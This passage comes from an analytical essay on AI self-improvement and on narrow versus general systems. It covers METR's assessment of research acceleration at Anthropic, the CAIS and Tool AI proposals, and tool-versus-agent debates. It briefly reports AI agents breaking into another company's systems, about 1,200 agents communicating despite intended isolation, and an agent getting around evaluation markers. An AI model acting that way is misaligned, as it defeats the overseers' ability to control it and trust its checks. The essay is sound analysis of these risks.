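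In 25 test cases, agents could write a tool for a harmless job and later reuse it where it might be dangerous. For example, a tool for unpacking archives might later receive an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The experiment had no earlier score for comparison, so it shows a hazard but not a decline in safety. Researchers also put malicious code into public software and had agents decide whether to adopt it. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time, but telling it to check for safety first raised this to 69%.

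The drops in refusals are large, but they come from short runs with 2025 models, so we don't know whether safety would have kept falling or levelled off. They do help explain why the stability that Everitt and colleagues proved for an ideal agent may not appear in practice. The systems in these experiments judged changes by performance on programming and other tasks rather than by their original goals, so a change that made an agent more willing to write malware could go unnoticed.

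Developers could add safety to the score, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for DGM, but a later agent might get around a safety test the way agent 114 got around the markers.

### Did any of these agents seek knowledge?

None of these experiments gave an agent knowledge as its final goal. DGM favours agents with few children when it selects parents, but that rule is part of the outer program, which the agents can't edit. The rule broadens the search without making any agent curious.

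The hyperagents came closest. Their first instruction was only to modify any part of the code, and they had access to earlier results. Some versions added a program to track every generation's scores, along with a memory for their conclusions. According to one note, the latest version was accepting 94% of papers because the previous change had overcorrected. The next change set clearer criteria for rejection.

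Knowledge was an instrumental goal here, because the notes helped raise the score and the search favoured agents that scored well. This somewhat supports the idea that systems will gather information without being told to, but these agents studied only their own work, in a sandbox with no general internet access. They showed no sign of seeking information that wouldn't help with the task.

Researchers could test whether a drive for knowledge would survive rewriting by putting a reward for information gain into code that an agent can edit, then checking whether later versions keep it when exploration lowers their scores. The test would be limited if the underlying model were frozen, because many of the agent's habits would come from training that it couldn't undo.

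## How far do today's AI systems improve themselves and make discoveries?

AI companies work on a much larger scale than these experiments, and they now use their current models to help build the next ones. This counts as self-improvement even though people direct the work. It supports the first claim more strongly the more the models speed up the work, and if they contribute ideas rather than only carry out other people's.

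### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate very uncertain and said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

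The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider, which seems right, because the confidence interval assumes that the index measures progress properly.

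Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower than METR's. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), mentions figures of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from documents that Anthropic published with two recent models. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

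Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar objection to the full set of scores. Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that, he puts the speed-up at a factor of about 1.4. Suppose the index rose by 10 points one year and 19 the next. If 5 of those 19 points came from a single large training run, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, and the index will rise by 14 the following year unless the company makes a similar jump in the size of its training run.

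The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the scores, which were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid giving away "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to achieve it.

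That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement. There are some grounds for trusting it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models. It was also willing to contradict its host. But Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention disagreements within METR's team, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who saw it might have reached a different figure.

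Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when METR compares the company's models with those of other companies instead of with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced.

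### The company's own estimate

A twofold speedup is a threshold in Anthropic's policy. If AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place.

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August 2026 that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

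The figure of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but it is uncertain by several tenths in either direction, so it shows almost nothing about which side the company was on. Readers of the public version could not tell how close it was. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which the company intends as an early warning.

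In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. A company could double its research speed, and then double it again, while people were still in charge of every project. This possibility is easy to overlook because recursive self-improvement in its full form involves no people, so it seems to start only when people are no longer involved.

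### How much of the speed comes from AI?

Anthropic has bought a great many computers, which can help a company improve its models faster, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although Infobae notes that this figure is also very uncertain.

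On the simplest reading, the rate of progress rose by 0.9, from 1 to 1.9, and AI is responsible for 0.72 of that increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. That alone would be weak evidence that AI contributed, since other things at the company probably changed that autumn too. But researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their own areas a lot. One said people found promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

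Researchers still mostly use the models as assistants. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Rodriguez reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision by August, up from almost none earlier in the year. This is consistent with METR's conclusion if that quarter is mostly less important work.

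Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports larger numbers. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that the best model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of the most capable internal model were claiming 12 times as much in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

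Even if the staff are right about themselves, it doesn't follow that the company is 12 times as fast. Anthropic explains this with *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how much faster that share becomes. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half alone, the whole goes only 1.85 times as fast. If AI did its half instantly, the whole would still go only twice as fast.

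Code review is now one of the bottlenecks at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company has given some of the reviewing to Claude too. It estimates that an automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A model reviewing code written by another model in the same family might overlook some of the same problems.

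Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs each kind of work in fixed amounts. In practice, when code takes little effort to write, people do things they would otherwise have skipped, so the extra code has some value even when other work doesn't keep up. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues from standard economic models that eight times as much code means researchers' total output has more than doubled, though others at METR disagree.

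A common model of this kind multiplies output by 8*ᵃ*, where *a* is the share of the work's value that comes from coding. Eight times as much code doubles output if coding accounts for a third of the value, but raises it by only 23% if coding accounts for a tenth. Kwa also has to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

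In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks that test scores in general overstate what AI can do. He compares forecasts based on METR's best-known measure, the length of task that a model can complete, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that real work is messier, that models complete much shorter tasks than forecast, and that the gap is growing. His data don't directly contradict METR's findings about Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. But METR's index has the weakness he describes. It covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR accepts that it may exaggerate the real improvement.

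### Will the acceleration feed itself?

A process can double in speed and then settle at the new rate. For an intelligence explosion of the kind Good imagined, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, which is hard because the easy improvements tend to go first. In a simple model,

time to the next generation = time to the last generation × *k*/*m*

where *k* is how much more work the next generation takes, and *m* is how much faster the latest model makes the research.

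Suppose the first generation took 12 months and each one takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If each new model makes research 1.8 times as fast as before, the next generations take 10 months, then 8.3, then 6.9. Even if the series never ended, all the intervals, including the first, would add up to six years. If each model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next generations take 15 months and then almost 19. AI speeds up AI research in both cases, but the process accelerates by itself only in the first.

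We can't tell from METR's assessment which case we are in, because it measures one change in speed and most of what METR learned about possible obstacles is redacted. Economists have begun to study the question formally, and Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed one new model of it for METR in July 2026. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no sign of a shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times during the investigation.

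Anthropic lists several things that could still slow the process, including shortages of chips and electricity. It also accepts that good research judgement might not come from larger versions of today's models, but it considers a stall unlikely because none of the trends it measures has started to flatten. That is fair evidence about the near future, but before a trend flattens, it looks much the same as one that will continue.

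Some experienced observers have changed their forecasts substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He now says he was seriously wrong, and treats METR's report as strong evidence for superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. These are personal judgements that extrapolate much further than METR does.

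A shorter development cycle weakens human control even if it never leads to an intelligence explosion. If a thorough safety check takes four months, a company can finish it before a 12-month cycle produces the next model. With a three-month cycle, the model would have helped build its successor before the check was finished.

### Can the models come up with ideas?

Running more experiments can partly make up for not having better ideas. If each idea independently has a 5% chance of working, a researcher who can hand ten to Claude has about a 40% chance that at least one works, compared with 5% for a researcher who can try only one.

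Making discoveries by trying many ideas depends on having a quick and reliable test. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 is good, and that the test passes every good idea along with 1% of the bad ones. If a machine tries 1,000 ideas, about 11 will pass, and only one will be good. A person with good judgement would have started with a shorter and better list, and would know which of the 11 to doubt.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, shows how much an AI system can achieve when there is a good test of its results. In this evolutionary algorithm, language models propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator scores each new version. One problem it worked on was multiplying two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 grids with 7 multiplications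 instead of 8, and using it twice reduces the 4×4 case to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

The method counts as creative because it is new, correct and valued by mathematicians. AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to do part of the computation used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. This is a case of a system helping to build its successor, though the gain was very small. In both cases people chose the problem and wrote the evaluator.

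Anthropic and METR have tested how models perform with less help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's results come from November 2026, when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests.

| Task | Who chose the problem | Who or what judged the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the code that trains a small model run faster | Anthropic | A timer and correctness checks | 52 times as fast; a skilled person reaches 4 times in four to eight hours |
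| Get a weak model to supervise a stronger one | Anthropic's researchers | A scoring rule written by people | Agents closed 97% of the gap; two people closed 23% |
| Pick the next step where a researcher had taken a detour | Anthropic's researchers | Another Claude model that knew how the session ended | Better than the person's choice 64% of the time |
| Design a new test for AI systems | METR | METR's staff | No design was useful |

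The models did best where a computer could check the answer and worst where experts had to judge whether the work was valuable. A likely reason is that the models were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Nobody can score a research direction this way, because it may take years to find out whether it was good.

In the second experiment, the "gap" is the difference between the stronger model's score with only the weak model's supervision and its score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, closing 97% of the gap would mean a score of 79.4, and closing 23% would mean 64.6. This experiment comes closest to independent research. The agents came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They had 800 hours of running time in total, about ten times as much as two people working an ordinary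 week. Their result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so some of their findings may have been specific to the small setting in which they could measure success.

The third experiment is easy to misread because Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with these results would be useful to researchers, but it isn't ready to direct research itself. Five months earlier, the best model had scored 51% on the first set, so scores on it are rising quickly.

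METR's staff set a harder standard, because a test for AI systems has to measure something that matters and be difficult to game. In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models, so the unreleased models behind Anthropic's latest speed-up might do better.

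A company that hands more of its research to AI will need better tests of the results, but the models failed at designing tests. If that weakness persists, they could speed up the building of new systems much more than the checking of them.

A machine can make important discoveries in mathematics without choosing its own questions. Rodriguez says that AI has helped to settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. People posed that problem, and they can check a proof regardless of how the machine found it. She also reports METR's observation that scores on maths tests have not accelerated much, although AI is now solving famous problems that had been open for decades. An index can therefore miss discoveries as well as overstate progress.

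In response to the complaint about originality, Anthropic argues that AI research seldom needs it. Ideas that change the whole field come years apart, and in between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Anthropic also has more ideas than it can pursue, which suggests that it needs more help choosing ideas than producing them.

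This is a good defence of the first claim, since a system could keep improving for a long time through competent routine work, with people making the few decisions that need taste. It is weaker support for the second claim, that a system will seek knowledge or novelty. In every case here with a known result, people supplied the problem, and nobody has shown that the models would have looked for one themselves. Deutsch thinks that a creative mind must be able to question its own goals, and he would say that these machines have not yet begun to be creative.

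### What developers have said they will do

Anthropic's policy calls for two main safeguards once two years of progress fit into one: making its models much harder to steal and monitoring all of its own AI development. According to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the company warned in a stock-market filing on 2 November 2026 that it might be close to this threshold, and said on 10 November that it should treat the threshold as reached. Rodriguez notes that it has committed only to evaluating the implications. In June, Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI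 supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. No developer has to act on that support, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing to mean that it will not slow down alone. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two more versions of Claude on 9 November. OpenAI is still working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

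## Would narrow systems avoid the danger?

Besides slowing down, developers could reduce the danger by concentrating on narrow systems. A program that models only proteins doesn't model the people who run it, so it can't plan how to get around them. It can only output a predicted shape, which biologists can check in a laboratory.

A narrow system can still be inventive. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes narrow AI as predictable in its scope but not in its results. AlphaGo's unexpected moves fit this description.

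### Two systems that stayed in their domains

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, taught itself chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, starting with only the rules. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats a loop:

1. The program looks ahead from the current position, using the network to decide which lines to examine, and picks a move.
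2. It plays a whole game against itself in this way.
3. A learning rule adjusts the network so that it better predicts the moves the search chose and the result of the game.
4. The improved network then guides a better search.

After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a later 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost 6. It surprised experts by giving up pieces for advantages that appeared many moves later.

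AlphaZero's training was self-improvement, and it was recursive in a limited way, because each version produced better training games for the next without human help. But AlphaZero only ever made legal moves.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 structures determined by experiment. It also had AlphaFold predict about 350,000 more, then retrained it with the most confident predictions added. In a contest that year on unpublished structures, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory results. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaFold isn't an agent even within its domain, because it doesn't choose a series of actions to achieve a goal.

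*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists features that can make an AI system more dangerous, including running for a long time without a reset, having a model of itself, and being able to change its own code or its channels to the outside world. AlphaFold has none of these. AlphaZero changes its own weights, but has no model of itself as a program on a computer.

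### What kept AlphaZero playing chess?

Three things might have limited AlphaZero: its learning rule, what it could observe, and what it could do.

The learning rule also worked for shogi and Go, so it wasn't specific to chess. DeepMind later used a version of AlphaZero to find faster ways to multiply grids of numbers. The rule would presumably have taught the program other tasks if DeepMind had connected it to them.

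AlphaZero's inputs mattered more. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that a system can't use information that it never receives and can't infer. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from the laws of physics. AlphaZero saw only positions in games, which contain no information about DeepMind or off switches.

But ignorance alone doesn't make a program safe. The imaginary chess agent in Everitt and colleagues' example typed its moves, so it could also type a command that changed its own goal. A program could stumble on such a command by trial and error without knowing it had designers. By contrast, a program that had read everything about DeepMind but could only make legal chess moves would have very little power to act on what it knew.

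AlphaZero was probably safe mainly because it could only make chess moves. Its fixed learning rule helped preserve that limit. If AlphaZero could have rewritten its own program, it would no longer have been limited to chess moves, because a program can open files and network connections unless something outside it prevents this. A self-improving system stays narrow only if it can't give itself new actions by changing itself.

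### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks developers could get all the benefits of general AI from a large collection of bounded systems. He calls this *Comprehensive AI Services*. A service does a particular task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for instance, takes in one text and returns another. The collection is general because one of its services develops new ones.

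Suppose a hospital wants a program that looks for fractures in X-rays. One service asks the doctors what they need, another suggests a design, and others train and test the program. The hospital gets a version that no longer learns. If it needs improving, the developers gather results from many hospitals and release a new version. None of these steps requires a program that rewrites itself.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research, which consists of tasks such as designing chips, writing tests and searching for better network designs. None of these requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these one by one, and each advance speeds up the next. AI technology then improves recursively without any single system improving itself.

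He expects competition to keep the services focused. A system that must translate well with as little computing as possible has little left over for anything else. He writes that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is plausible when unrelated abilities take extra resources, but less so when the abilities needed for the task are also useful for something else. For example, the skill a system uses to find and fix bugs also helps it find bugs to exploit.

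Separate services can also check one another. If three reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous designs, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if they are copies of the same model, they may all miss the same 10%.

Drexler concludes that self-modifying general agents offer "no compelling value", since a collection of services could do whatever such agents could. But he thinks the danger remains. He accepts that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that services could help people build these agents, and that somebody probably will build them unless others actively prevent it.

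Drexler also argues that basic AI research can safely run fast with little supervision, because its results need not affect the outside world directly. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against relying on this, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test. Drexler could reply that these were general agents with far more freedom than a bounded service should have, but enforcing those bounds would still be difficult.

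### Leaving out one property

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is less optimistic that companies will choose the safer design on their own. He thinks the most dangerous systems would combine autonomy (acting without much supervision), generality, and high intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. He wants developers to leave out at least one of these properties, and calls the resulting systems "Tool AI". A self-driving car is autonomous and competent but narrow. A personal assistant could be autonomous and general if its abilities were modest, and a very capable general system could be passive. He warns that Tool AI can still be dangerous, in the way a chainsaw is.

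Aguirre wants governments to enforce this in two main ways. The first is to make developers of systems that combine all three properties liable for any harm those systems caused, even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems could qualify for an exemption.

A hypothetical company expects to earn $10 billion from a general agent or $7 billion from a set of narrow tools, and the agent has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm to other people. The company will build the agent unless it has to pay for the harm. Liability would add an expected cost of $5 billion, which would leave the agent worth $5 billion, less than the tools. Liability works only if the company could pay. A fine also can't deter anyone from a disaster that leaves no court to impose it, so Aguirre also wants personal liability for executives and power for judges to stop dangerous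 projects.

His other measure is a cap on computing power, initially 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations a second to run it. By his estimates, AlphaFold needed about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to train, so the training cap is about five million times that amount. The running cap would allow about 30,000 copies of the original GPT-4 to work at roughly the speed of human thought.

The caps would need to fall as methods improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable systems, a model that needed 10²⁷ operations would need about 10²⁵ five years later.

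A cap loose enough to allow narrow scientific tools would also allow harmful ones. Aguirre suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and passive. Such a system might never escape human control, but someone could use it to design a disease.

He admits that some cures would take longer to arrive under his approach. He thinks people could still build more powerful systems later if they learned how to do so safely, but they might not be able to undo a mistake made in a hurry.

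### A narrow system that does AI research

AlphaZero is safe partly because its training in chess includes nothing about its overseers or how they could shut it down. A system specialized in AI research would also be narrow, but its expertise would cover how developers train, test, monitor and shut down systems like itself, so it would lack this protection.

It could also build a broader system. A program without any knowledge of politics or medicine could still design a training method for a model that learns about both. Salib's warning applies here too, since a narrow improver with no concept of its own goals wouldn't recognize any danger in what it was building.

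Even separate tools could make research much faster. By Amdahl's law, if they did 95% of the work instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. People could make every important decision and still have too little time to think each one through. Narrow systems could supply the improvements to a general system, so narrow design doesn't refute the first claim, that a general system can keep improving itself.

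Drexler's best reply is to keep the parts of the research separate. A service that only proposes network designs needs no access to the computers that train them, and another service can test its proposals. People would decide what to build. With those limits, a design service would have little more power to act than AlphaZero. But every handover takes time, and a company that let one system run the whole process might overtake one that didn't.

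Aguirre would go further and forbid systems that can autonomously improve themselves. That seems a better rule than exempting all narrow systems, but regulators would have to decide how much human supervision makes the process no longer autonomous, since a person could approve changes without reading them.

### When services add up to an agent

Suppose a business owner asks a planning service to increase profits. The service suggests a new product, sends instructions to other services that write code, buy advertising and make payments, then uses the results to plan the next step. No service has a goal beyond its current task. But if the process runs by itself, the services as a whole are pursuing profit, which makes the combined system an agent.

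Drexler accepts that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with him, questions many of his conclusions. Its central objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

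The designers of such a collection can control its connections. A service can't pass on information it doesn't have, and people can monitor the requests that services send one another. In one of Drexler's examples, it would be normal for a system that organises food production to request help with cooking and delivery, but a request for instructions on making a nerve poison should set off an alarm. Aguirre also favours combining components, provided people can understand and supervise the combination.

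These are advantages over a single opaque agent, but they last only if the connections stay as designed. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. The business owner might also remove the safeguards deliberately. If approving each step takes an hour and rivals don't do it, an owner who wants more money will be tempted to stop requiring approval.

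### Breadth that nobody asked for

Drexler wrote his report just before large language models changed how developers make specialised systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, objects that he left out foundation models, which developers train on a very wide range of data and then adapt to particular jobs. The essay's author had understood the report to predict a separate model, trained from scratch, for every task in the economy, though Drexler may not have meant that. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler reviews the report himself and concludes that its general picture fits quite well, although language models turned out very differently from anything he had expected.

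Broad training may sometimes be the only practical way to teach a narrow skill. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this with a puzzle. A small network saw 64 random bits and had to say whether certain bits among them included an odd number of 1s. The easy versions each used one of four groups of four bits, and the hard version used all 16 of those bits together.

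The researchers trained 40 networks on only the hard version, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They then trained 40 networks on a mixture of the easy and hard versions, and 27 learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples.

A learner can make almost no partial progress on the hard version, because changing any one of the 16 bits reverses the answer. The task is much easier for a network that can already tell whether each group is odd or even. If the groups are odd, even, odd and odd, the network only has to detect that three are odd, which makes the total odd.

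Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a library of books. Still, a similar effect could help explain why models with broad training are so good at particular tasks.

Developers might train a broad model and then cut out the skills they don't want. In experiments on networks with two sets of skills, the unwanted skills often partly returned after a little more training, because both sets shared some of the same neurons. Removal worked better after training with a penalty that pushed the network to use fewer neurons. These networks were tiny, so the results don't show that anyone could reliably remove knowledge of computer security from a leading language model.

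Drexler would allow a system broad knowledge but limit what it does with it. A good translator may need to know about chemistry, history and psychology, even though its only product is a translation. The same kind of limit kept AlphaZero playing chess. But developers can easily repurpose a broad model by giving it different instructions and tools. Aguirre similarly acknowledges that raising one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous.

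### Do specialised systems still win in science?

Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent system in any particular domain was a general one, though they allowed for exceptions. Results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems support their claim. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's problems. A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, scored 35.

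Proteins are a major exception. General models haven't made AlphaFold and its successors obsolete, or the specialised models that forecast the weather. Both fields have large collections of measurements, which reading more text doesn't replace, and scientists can score predictions against what really happens. General models seem to have the advantage on problems that can be written in words or code, which unfortunately include most of AI research.

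A scientist can also use both, with a general model choosing which proteins to study and AlphaFold predicting their shapes. This makes AlphaFold no more dangerous, but it lets the general model do more. Excellent narrow tools don't remove the reason to build a general agent, and may strengthen it, because the agent can use them all.

### What buyers pay for

A general model is convenient for buyers because they can use one product to answer letters, write software and analyse accounts instead of finding a new supplier for each job. Developers stand to gain even more. Aguirre thinks AI companies hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by replacing human labour.

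Investors have backed that hope. On 31 March 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. On the same day, Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AlphaFold's successors, announced a $600 million round. Two companies are only a rough guide, but investors put more money into general systems because office work as a whole is a much bigger business than drug design.

Drexler would answer that buyers want the work done, not an agent with its own plans. That is probably true of a hospital that wants to read X-rays, but less true of someone who wants a machine to make money by whatever legal means it can find, since that buyer values the product because it has no fixed task.

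Cost pushes some buyers towards smaller models. Aguirre notes that developers already make specialised models from larger ones because the specialised models are cheaper to run. But someone has to build the large general model first, so this trend doesn't eliminate general systems. If governments want companies to stop at narrow tools, they will probably have to change what is profitable or ban general systems.

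### How four designs compare

The ratings below are judgements and assume that narrow systems can act only within their domain. A self-improving system whose domain is AI research belongs in the bottom row if it can also train and run what it designs.

| Design | Keeps improving itself? | Seeks knowledge or novelty? | Conflicts with human wishes? | Beyond people's power to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
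| Narrow and fixed, such as AlphaFold | No | No | Only through error or misuse | Very unlikely |
| Narrow and self-improving, such as AlphaZero | Yes, within its domain | Only within its domain | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| General, without goals of its own | Only if people use it to build a successor | Only on request | Possible, through bad answers or misuse | Unlikely, unless someone turns it into an agent |
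| General, self-improving agent | Plausible | Likely when it helps with a task | Plausible | Plausible |

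## Can a system produce knowledge without goals of its own?

Developers could also build a general system without goals of its own. The system would answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. If that works, the second claim fails, because the system would supply knowledge without seeking it. People would still get much of the scientific benefit.

### Tools and oracles

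*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI, made a well-known early case that a system can produce knowledge without goals of its own. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick her into taking the first.

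Karnofsky called such a program a *tool*. Tools and agents both start by calculating from their data which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out.

People had already discussed *oracles*, machines that only answer questions, but they often imagined an oracle as an agent locked in a box. An agent that wanted to be right as often as possible might steer people towards easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Karnofsky's tool has no such motive, because it isn't trying to be right in future.

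The essayist Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is economic. People ask for directions because they want to arrive, so they will prefer a car that drives itself. Human supervisors also slow a fast program down, as Amdahl's law implies, and can make the results worse. When people and chess programs first played as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including misclicks.

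The second reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to look at. Suppose a drug starts to work at one of 1,000 possible doses. A researcher can find that dose in 10 tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, but would need 999 if they had to choose every test in advance.

Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. A tool can work out which test would be most useful and explain why, and a person can then run it. The drug company still needs only 10 tests, with a person approving each one. These approvals add little delay in medicine, where each test may take weeks, but a person could not approve choices that a program makes thousands of times a second.

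Gwern also gives a short proof that agents must be at least as good as tools, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This is true of the best possible agent, but training may not produce that agent. The proof also leaves out harm. An agent that answers slightly more questions correctly than a tool is still worse overall if it occasionally breaks into another company's computers.

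More troublingly, a tool may contain something like an agent. Gwern considered this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model, proved good at imitating agents, although its developers had trained it only to predict text.

### How Scientist AI would work

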